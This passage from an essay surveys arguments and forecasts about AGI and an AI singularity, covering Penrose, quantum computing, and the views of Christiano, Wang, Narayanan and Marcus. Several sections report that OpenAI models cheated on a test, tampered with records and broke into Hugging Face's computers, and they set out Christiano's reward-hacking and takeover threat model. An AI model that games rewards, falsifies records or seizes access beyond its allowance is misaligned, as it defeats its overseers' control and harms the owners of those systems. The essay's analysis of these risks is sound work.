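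Penrose starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of formal rules that a computer could follow and that is strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement about numbers that the rules cannot prove. Penrose argues that a human mathematician who understands the rules can still see that the statement is true, so the mathematician cannot merely be following those rules. Since this holds for any such set of rules, he concludes that human understanding is not a computation.

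He then looks for something in physics that a computer could not reproduce, and he finds a candidate in the way a quantum combination of states gives way to a single one. In his theory this happens without anyone measuring it. Two superposed arrangements of matter bend space and time slightly differently, and the combination becomes unstable after a time of about

τ ≈ ħ / E_G,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, a fixed number that sets the scale of quantum effects, and E_G is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements. The larger the difference, the sooner the collapse. Hameroff proposed that these collapses take place in microtubules, protein tubes that form part of the skeleton of every neuron, and that the brain coordinates them into moments of consciousness lasting perhaps a fortieth of a second.

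Most critics reject the first step. A mathematician can see that Gödel's statement is true only by assuming that the rules are consistent, and people cannot be sure that their own reasoning is consistent. Gödel's theorem does not rule out the possibility that human thought follows a very complicated and slightly unreliable set of rules.

The physicist Max Tegmark challenged the biology in *Importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). He calculated how long a quantum superposition could survive in the brain before collisions with nearby ions and water molecules destroyed it. He got about 10⁻¹³ seconds for microtubules and about 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron in a combination of firing and not firing. Neurons take roughly a thousandth of a second to fire, so the superposition would be gone long before the brain could use it.

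Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had not tested their theory, because he had assumed a different kind of superposition along the microtubule. When they corrected the distance between the superposed states, the treatment of electric charge and the properties of the surroundings, they calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. This was up to a billion times longer than Tegmark's estimate, but still hundreds of times shorter than the required fortieth of a second. They suggested that ordered water and a protective gel around the microtubules might make the superposition last long enough.

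Nobody has shown that these protections work in a living brain. In 2024 a group led by the neuroscientist Michael Wiest found that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under anaesthetic. The theory had predicted such an effect, but the result shows only that microtubules play a part in anaesthesia, which they could do without quantum computing. People are also not especially good at the tasks at which quantum computers are expected to excel, such as factoring large numbers. In his 1998 essay, Bostrom considered the theory implausible and assumed that quantum effects do not matter for modelling the brain.

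Even if Penrose is right, his theory counts against the claim that quantum computers will produce AGI. A quantum computer also follows an algorithm, and it can calculate only what an ordinary computer could, given enough time. If human understanding is beyond all computation, it is beyond Willow and its successors too. Under his theory, building a mind would require a device that exploits the gravitational collapse he proposes, and no company is working from a design for one.

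The performance of current AI is a more practical objection to Penrose's argument. Every leading model runs on ordinary chips, and among the things these models do best is mathematics, the field from which Penrose took his argument. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

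AGI means the ability to do mental tasks, with or without conscious experience. A defender of Penrose can say that the models produce proofs without understanding them, and that may be true, but a system that took over most mental work without being conscious would matter just as much to the people whose work it took. Some ability the models lack, such as common sense in the physical world, may still depend on a quantum process, but so far nobody has identified such an ability.

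### AI and quantum computers helping each other

Neven, who used to work on AI, says in the Willow post that advanced AI "will significantly benefit from access to quantum computing". He expects quantum machines to collect training data that ordinary machines cannot, to train certain kinds of model, and to simulate systems in which quantum effects matter. If AI in turn helps people build better quantum computers, the two technologies could form a loop like those Forethought describes for software and chips.

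The second half of that loop already exists. When a quantum computer checks itself for errors, the checks produce a pattern of alarms, and a program called a decoder has to work out which qubits most likely went wrong. A wrong guess adds a new error. In superconducting machines, the decoder has about a millionth of a second for each round of checks.

Neural networks are well suited to learning to read noisy patterns. In 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaQubit, a decoder trained first on simulated errors and then on real ones from Sycamore. It made about 6% fewer mistakes than the most accurate existing method, which was impractically slow, and 30% fewer than a faster one. AlphaQubit was also too slow to correct errors on a superconducting chip in real time.

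In 2025, researchers reported using AI to help control quantum computers. The settings of a quantum chip drift, and engineers normally stop a calculation to adjust them, which would be unworkable for calculations that last days. Google researchers used a learning program to adjust the settings while the chip was running, with the errors detected by error correction as feedback. When they deliberately made the chip drift, its error rate was about 3.5 times as stable with the program as without it. In the same year, a Chinese team used AI to calculate how laser beams should move atoms into place for a quantum computer, and arranged about 2,000 atoms in 60 milliseconds.

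These are useful gains on hard engineering problems. However, all of the AI involved runs on ordinary chips, so for now a larger quantum computer adds to the demand for ordinary computing. A feedback loop would also require quantum computers to improve AI. If AI made quantum computers arrive ten years sooner but they did little for AI, quantum computing would be one more field that AI had sped up. Google's researchers claimed the first "verifiable quantum advantage" on Willow, which *Our quantum hardware* (Chen and Devoret, 2025) called a critical step towards useful quantum computing, but the calculation concerned how a disturbance spreads through a quantum system and did not train an AI.

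Quantum computing companies have good reason to stress the connection anyway. Neven wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet run a calculation on a quantum chip that was both useful and beyond an ordinary computer, so the companies have to raise money on what the machines may do later, and investors are putting their money into AI. Google calls its laboratory Quantum AI, and Neven says he chose the name because he expects AI to benefit from quantum computing. He may well believe this, but he also has an interest in promoting the connection because he runs the laboratory.

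A commenter on Aaronson's review of Kaku accused him of harming young researchers by criticizing a book that would bring the field money and jobs. Aaronson replied that he put truth above funding and that, in his experience, inflated claims about quantum computing mostly bring money to the worst work and crowd out serious research.

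## Two rival views: soon but steerable, or slow and ordinary

Two groups that disagree about much else both reject the claim that an AI singularity is inescapable. Some of the people who most fear superintelligence expect it within a few years, built on ordinary chips, but deny that the outcome is fixed. Other researchers expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, with people in charge throughout.

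### The Hinton Lectures

Paul Christiano made the most detailed recent case for the first view in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training models on people's judgements of their answers that made ChatGPT possible. He later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke only for himself. He opened by saying that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including Donald Trump, would have as much chance as one person against the US military.

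Christiano's explanation of why AI might turn on its developers starts with training. Developers reward models for high scores, so the models learn to pursue them, and cheating is sometimes the easiest way to get one. When developers penalise cheating, a model may learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. His main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's models cheated on a test. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he said they also tampered with records. They ended up controlling the computers on which OpenAI was running the test. Christiano thinks a takeover attempt would follow almost the same course. The main differences are that these agents were not treating people as obstacles or trying to take over completely.

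The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, largely agrees with Christiano but lists several ways such an incident could stop short of disaster. For example, an AI might get its reward and then stop trying to control anything else, or people might notice in time.

In the second lecture, Christiano explained why the machines might win. He said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the whole previous decade, and asked what would happen if it did the same for machine learning. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he conceded machine learning is "messier" and needs more computing power, but said it also attracts far more money and attention. Judging by progress since 2018, he thought that in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform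 the best humans at everything and think much faster.

Christiano gives several probabilities that rest on different assumptions. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip". On the podcast Zvi discusses, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Multiplying the two gives roughly 17%, which fits his remark that at full speed the risk over the next year is well above 10%. He expects companies to take more care, and his overall estimate of the risk for the year is nearer 10% than 1%.

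In September, according to Infobae, he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. His one-year figure therefore more than doubled in about two months. His main reasons for the change are the mathematics and new data on the pace of research at Anthropic, but he also says any such number is a subjective opinion. He has no model to calculate it from and no comparable past events to count.

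Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate after whom the lectures are named, found them terrifying. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that on 11 November he repeated Christiano's warning that a takeover could come within 18 months and said he would pass it on to a group of government leaders that Friday. His alarm adds authority to Christiano's estimate but no separate evidence for it. Hinton's own estimate, from December 2024, was a 10 to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, he has also said that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, a deadline that makes sense only if acting before it would help.

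Christiano's hope rests mostly on slowing down, because he doubts that the technical fixes will be ready. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he says that the training method he helped invent "will probably break down at some point", and he puts his own research group's chance of finding a replacement closer to 10% than 50%. He wants to slow down now because he expects it to be harder later. Suppose a company holds back its newest model because it is dangerous. If a rival government then steals the model, the company is in a close race with someone who may be less careful, and it can no longer safely wait. Security has to improve before that happens, which takes time. On this account, the outcome depends on what people do, but they may have only a few years, or months, to act.

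### Wang, Kokotajlo and the path that is "not inevitable"

Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, reached a similar position with a shorter argument. On 22 November he posted an essay prompted by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with Claude and announced it two days earlier.

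Wang argues from hard problems to easier ones. In Raj's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026), he starts with December 2024, when an OpenAI model began solving the hardest problems in a mathematics contest for American high-school students. Wang thinks those problems take more intellect than most engineers and business people need at work. Yet the model could not do those people's jobs, so he concludes that it lacked knowledge of the field, context and practical skill rather than intelligence. Models have since gained much of what was missing, especially in coding. According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he calls AI research "much less intellectually demanding" than the Riemann hypothesis, so he expects models to automate that research and improve themselves.

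Wang says the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". These gaps are the weak point in the argument, because they can take a long time to close even if they require no genius. For example, an experiment that needs thousands of chips for a month will take that long no matter who designed it.

Wang finds it hard to imagine people controlling unconstrained self-improvement, or a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. But he also criticises the AI industry for "lazy thinking" that treats superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only open question. The next day he wrote, "This path is not inevitable." He pointed out that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model for months, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, had asked all laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of pursuing self-improvement.

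Wang's essay is much vaguer about what should happen next. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, agreed with its general argument but complained that Wang never says Meta will slow down or that governments should force it to. Fithian proposes immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating with China to do the same. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that Wang asks the industry to leave its "default path" without saying whether Meta is on it.

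Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which competition between the United States and China speeds the way to superintelligence and may end in a takeover by AI whose goals conflict with people's. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him about the scenario for the podcast 80,000 Hours, reports that his median forecast for AGI was then 2029. He expected progress to speed up because AI would take over AI research and learn to plan longer tasks, and because competition would override normal caution. None of those reasons involves quantum computing. Once AGI exists in data centres, he expects the main obstacle to be getting it to act in the physical world, an obstacle that a quantum computer would not remove.

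The group now thinks superintelligence could emerge in one to ten years, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Kokotajlo thinks the companies have no adequate plan for controlling it. He adds that controlling it would bring a different danger, because a tiny group of people would command a population of obedient superintelligences. Even so, he thinks the outcome can still be changed. In July 2026 he returned to the podcast for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) with what he calls Plan A, which includes a deal between the United States and China to slow down.

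### A powerful but ordinary technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of the second view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They object to treating AI like a separate species with its own purposes and the potential for superintelligence. According to a course page at Aalborg University, they conclude that AI's effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions are enough to keep people in control.

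The argument depends on separating what a model can do from what people do with it. Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into four stages. First, a language model gains a new capability, such as writing code. Developers then build a product around it, such as a code editor. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. Finally, people and organisations adapt to what has become possible.

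A model that reads X-rays better than any radiologist is of no use to a hospital until somebody builds software that works with the hospital's records. Some doctors will then try it. The larger effects come only when hospitals change how they staff their departments, insurers decide what to pay for, and courts settle who is liable for a mistake, which faster chips don't speed up. On this view, the Riemann proof is evidence about the first stage and very little else, and most of the time goes into Wang's "know-how, plumbing, and experimentation."

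The stages fit technologies that somebody has to choose to use, but they are less reassuring about a system that can affect people who never chose to use it. Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's models for the models to break into it. AI research also does not need to wait for hospitals to adopt AI, because a few companies can change how they work much faster than a whole economy can.

In a 2026 post about Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does, Narayanan answers the second of these objections. He says people wrongly equate delegating a task to AI, automating the task, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. He cites software engineering as a precedent. A year earlier, many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Many teams have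 since reached that point, and he says they still need engineers, ship new features only moderately faster, and have not clearly given users better software.

He thinks research will go the same way. AI can do anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, but people still have to do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. Since before AI, individual researchers have become more productive while collective scientific progress, by most measures, has slowed. AI could make this worse if everyone consults similar models and ends up with similar ideas. Christiano reads the evidence from Anthropic differently, as consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over the past 6 to 12 months, even after accounting for the bottlenecks.

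Narayanan concedes that whether AI stays normal depends on what companies do with it. He thinks the human bottleneck is good because it gives people enough chances to check what AI is doing. A closed loop, in which AI builds its successors with no human involved, could take those chances away. He thinks regulating such loops would be better than limiting computing power or banning superintelligence.

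Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, a list of their essays, includes a 2024 piece arguing that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Christiano's estimates are open to that criticism, which he partly accepts. But a risk that nobody can measure may still be large, and any government policy, including doing nothing, relies on some view of it.

More readers took an interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they found this strange and questioned how good people's evidence could be if one product release changed their minds about where AI was heading. By the same standard, one theorem should not be enough to convert anyone to Wang's view.

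### Marcus and the ten tasks

Gary Marcus thinks that superintelligence may come one day, but most likely not this decade. In August 2026 he argued that AI had not met any of the usual meanings of "singularity". People have not merged with machines. The promised age of abundance has not come, and companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly hiring again. AI is also still under human control, he argued, because "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to", and he thinks greed is the main reason people don't. In his view, OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in if the company had left them on. But he also warns that superintelligence could be out of control unless safety work improves radically.

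His ten tasks are the terms of a bet. In Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, the two men list what AI would have to do:

- follow an unfamiliar film, including its plot twists and jokes
- do much the same with a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
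- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre discoveries
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human help. If it can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At face value, those odds are fair to Brundage only if he is at least 91% sure of winning. Brundage is in the first camp because he expects very rapid progress by default and thinks there should be ways to slow it.

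In August, Marcus counted at most two of the tasks as ones AI could do. The Riemann proof came later, and it may not qualify as a discovery under the terms of the bet because a mathematician worked on it with Claude.

The bet is also a poor test of whether AGI has arrived. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need an expert, and four push the limits of the most proficient humans. If a system could do only the six tasks in the first two groups, Marcus would win, even though the system might be able to do most people's mental work. The list also leaves out robotics, so it doesn't test the physical skills that Marcus and others consider a weakness of AI.

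### No single ladder

In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026) of the University of Sydney argue that it makes no sense to ask when machines will pass humans, because there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They argue that human intelligence belongs to a living body that has needs and learns constantly by acting in the world. A language model has no body and no stake in anything, yet it drafts contracts better than nearly everyone, while failing badly at other tasks that any child can do.

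This is a good argument against Gawdat's prediction of AI a billion times smarter than people, which assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale with equal units. It also weakens Wang's inference from the Riemann hypothesis to AI research, because a problem that is harder for people is not necessarily harder for a machine. It does less to weaken Christiano's warning about hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons, because a machine much better than people in those areas would be dangerous even if it failed at simple everyday tasks.

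Riemer and Peter also say that today's models cannot improve themselves. Training fixes a model's internal settings, which don't change while people use it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Any improvement needs another training run, which people start. This is true, but a model with fixed settings can do research for its successor, so the question is how much of that research people still do.

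Nick Bostrom's view now falls between the two. The Week quotes him as seeing the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current AI, which puts him closer to Christiano. But he agrees with Riemer and Peter that the models do not learn continually from experience. He compares working with one to having a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

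His comparison helps explain why a model can contribute to a famous proof but still not replace an office manager. A proof requires little knowledge of any particular workplace, while the manager's job depends largely on things learned there. If companies find a way for models to keep what they learn, many copies at once could quickly build up the missing know-how Wang describes. Otherwise, people will have to keep supplying it.

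### Where the positions part

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) separates three claims that people who expect superintelligence soon usually make together: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and the world will change radically very soon afterwards. Each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale, so a person can accept the direction and doubt the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, expect AI to transform society but not quickly. The table compares the three positions with the premises of the no-escape claim and puts the two parts of premise 4 on separate rows.

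| Premise | No-escape claim | Soon but steerable | Slow and ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is here or a few years off | Yes | Probably | Doubtful, and no single threshold would bring sudden change |
| 2. It will quickly become superintelligent | Yes | Likely if companies go at full speed | Unlikely while people do the work between the tasks |
| 3. Quantum computing will multiply its power and break codes | Yes | Plays no part in the argument | Plays no part in the argument |
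| 4a. Nobody can stop the development | Yes, because of competition | No, but stopping gets harder with time | No |
| 4b. Nobody can control the result | Yes, because it will be smarter | Likely true of superintelligence built in haste | No, provided people keep enough points of oversight |

The two views differ most on the work that remains once a model is clever enough. Wang and Narayanan describe this work in similar terms, as know-how, experiments and practical arrangements, but Wang thinks AI will soon take it over and Narayanan thinks it will still require people. Their disagreement about control follows largely from this. Marcus is right that people can shut the systems off today, and Christiano's proposal to slow down assumes this. He doubts people will still be able to in a year or two, after AI has learned to do its own research. Narayanan expects people to stay involved for much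 longer, but he too would start by regulating the process that could end their involvement.

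## How close general AI is: forecasts, surveys and test results

The no-escape claim starts from the premise that AGI is here or a few years off. Forecasters who follow the subject closely give dates from 2027 to the end of the century. Some of that gap reflects disagreement about AI, but much of it arises because they were forecasting different things and made their forecasts at different times.

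### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. AI Impacts also regularly surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest of these surveys, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 but published only in September 2026. Anyone can submit forecasts on the website Metaculus. Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of the Metaculus question on AGI from late February 2026, when about 1,800 people had answered it.

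The earliest dates for general AI come from Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised the group's forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. Anthropic surveyed its own staff and had the polling firm Morning Consult put the same questions to the public. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports the results.

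| Who answered | When | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if it happens this century (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) |
| Superforecasters, same panel | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if it happens this century |
| 1,580 researchers, Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
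| Same survey | December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Metaculus users, Longterm Wiki | February 2026 | First general AI system | April 2033 |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| 103 researchers, Playtech | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22% say it exists, 24% within two years |
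| 1,334 Anthropic staff, NDTV | August 2026 | AI makes a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
| 10,980 US adults, NDTV | August 2026 | Same | 39% expect it by 2030 |

### Why the dates lie decades apart

Forecasts and surveys use the label "AGI" for different milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute defines it as a system on general sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Cybernews set a much lower standard, which is one reason more than a fifth of its respondents thought AI had already met it. Metaculus includes physical skill, since its general AI must be able to assemble a model car when connected to a robot.

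The institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Before giving those dates, panel members estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. The median answer was 80%. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is 40%. The same calculation gives a chance of about 20% by 2039 and 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians of two separate answers do not combine exactly.

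In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts separately when AI will be able to do knowledge-work jobs and when it will actually do them. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of these jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. After AGI arrives, he expects a delay before AI does even half of those jobs, because companies have to release it, regulators have to allow it and somebody has to fit it into each workplace. He gives a 25% chance that this delay is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten.

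Adding the two medians gives 2034 for AI that *can* do the jobs and about 2044 for AI that *does* half of them. A newspaper could accurately report either that he expects AI to be ready for office work in eight years or that he expects office work to look much the same until the 2040s. The first date matters to someone worried about an AI takeover, while a worker worried about a salary cares mostly about the second.

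Forecasts vary with wording even when the milestones are logically almost the same. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to take over every occupation. Yet the AI Impacts respondents put the occupation milestone 56 years after the task milestone. According to Portfolio, the researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and wording contribute. The 2023 survey also found a large gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports medians of 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. Perhaps respondents think of tasks they have seen AI do when asked about "every task", but of nurses and judges when asked about "every occupation".

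The headline year also depends on how the organisers combine the answers. In the 2023 wave, AI Impacts gave half of the respondents a probability and asked for a year, and gave the other half a number of years and asked for a probability. It fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The resulting single year hides how little the researchers agree. A median of 2042, for example, could include answers as far apart as 2028 and 2150. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the range of individual answers and, with less confidence, merging the two milestones into one forecast.

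A large sample can still be unrepresentative. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10%. It took the addresses from papers published in 2023, and the largest AI companies now publish less in the venues where those papers appeared, so the people closest to the newest systems are probably underrepresented. The Cybernews poll had only 103 respondents, so chance alone could shift its percentages by eight to ten points. Its answers also fit together oddly. About 66% of respondents thought AGI was here or would come within five years, and 52% thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% thought both.

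Anthropic's staff are close to the newest systems, but they have a financial interest in them. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* notes that the company sells Claude in a market where a firm's value depends heavily on what people expect of AI. Yet on complex tasks, staff mostly don't rate today's models far above what the public does, which one would expect if they were simply talking up the product. About a quarter of each group thinks current AI can design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expect AI to do such a study on its own by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. For each of the survey's tasks, between 19% and 40% of the public think AI will never manage it, while no more than 2% of staff do.

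Some of that gap may come from experience. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before release. More of the public have manual or service jobs. The same report says staff expect AI to be able to do 95% of the work of building a new model by the end of 2030. When Morning Consult repeated the Nobel question with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting such a discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%.

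Growth forecasts can depend heavily on the method used to obtain them. Anthropic's researchers used people's answers in the same survey to calculate the economic growth those answers implied for 2030. The median was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public, compared with actual growth of 2.2% in 2025. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked for growth forecasts directly, from groups that included academic economists, the public and employees of AI companies. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year. The samples and dates differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 14 or 15 percentage points between Anthropic's staff and the employees of AI companies in the second study. More likely, many people haven't worked out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy.

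The survey answers are also old. When AI Impacts published its newest results, they were about 21 months old and predated most of the progress that now shapes the debate. The Forecasting Research Institute finished polling in May 2026, before many of the year's largest results. Forecasts can change a lot in a few months. In August Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, which his group defines as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, after the non-profit research group METR estimated how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, everyone who wrote the forecast update thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with moving the forecast earlier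 but puts the chance for 2027 below 50%.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters and finds that they mostly moved their dates closer in 2023 and 2024, further away in 2025, and closer again in early 2026. The AI Impacts median has moved closer in every wave, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the newest wave. People who weigh evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. The steady shift in the median therefore suggests that researchers have been slow to take in new evidence, although different people answered each time.

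### Eight thousand predictions

Newspapers often quote a collection by AIMultiple, a technology research firm, which pools more than 8,000 predictions by scientists, entrepreneurs and members of forecasting sites. Much of the collection comes from a few large surveys, including earlier rounds of the AI Impacts survey, so it adds less to those surveys than readers might expect from its size.

Averaging forecasts helps when people make independent errors about the same thing. If 8,000 people each guessed the date of AGI with a typical error of 20 years, and their errors were independent, the average would be accurate to within about three months, since 20 divided by the square root of 8,000 is roughly 0.22 years. Nobody believes the date is known that precisely. Forecasters read the same papers, use the same models and share the same assumptions, and averaging does not remove an error they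 all make.

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 researchers in the newest AI Impacts survey predicted when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Surveying ten times as many people from the same community would probably have produced a median about as wrong, because the respondents shared the same error.

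Pooling forecasts for different milestones is also a problem. Averaging the two AI Impacts medians, 2042 and 2098, gives 2070, which is not the median for either question. Pooling forecasts from different years is no better, because those made before ChatGPT count as much as those made after it. Such a collection cannot give a best estimate of when AGI will arrive, but it can show how expectations have changed, or that entrepreneurs tend to give earlier dates than researchers.

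### What AI can do on tests

Test results don't depend on opinions about the future, but using them to predict a date does. Forecasters most often use METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI model. The model's 80% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time.

The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute began polling. The experts, superforecasters and members of the public it polled all expected the longest horizon to reach between three and four hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the poll closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

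If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time it takes to grow from H₀ to H is

t = d × log₂(H / H₀),

where d is the time one doubling takes. In April Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put d at 4 months in Kokotajlo's view and 4.5 in Lifland's, down from 5.5. A natural target is a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, because METR defines AGI as AI that automates most non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. From 3.1 hours to 167 is 5.75 doublings. At 4 months each, that takes 23 months and gives April 2028. At 4.5 months it gives July 2028, and at 5.5 months the end of 2028. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) arrives at a similar date, with a tentative extrapolation in which AI can carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

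The first assumption, steady doubling, is already in some doubt. In late October Todd thought his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 was on track. If he is right, the horizon will have doubled only once in nearly eight months. With a doubling time of eight months, month-long tasks would not come until early 2030. Part of the difference comes from starting at Mythos, which set a record well above the previous one. Projections that start from a record tend to be too high. Some forecasters, however, expect the doublings to speed up, which would bring the date before 2028.

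The calculation also assumes that employers can tolerate one failure in five, and that success on software tasks, where it is fairly clear whether the program works, carries over to jobs where success is harder to judge. No one knows how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace a programmer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness and doubt that any finite horizon would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because a new model impressed him.

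The assumptions matter less for nearer targets. The median expert on the panel expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. With doublings every 4 to 4.5 months, AI would reach that level in autumn 2026, and even at the slower pace that Todd's forecast implies, it would do so in spring 2027.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. It consists of real freelance projects, and an AI's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its result at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about sixteen times as high, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best model still falls short on most of the projects, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's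 definition requires AI to beat professionals on at least 90% of tasks in every occupation.

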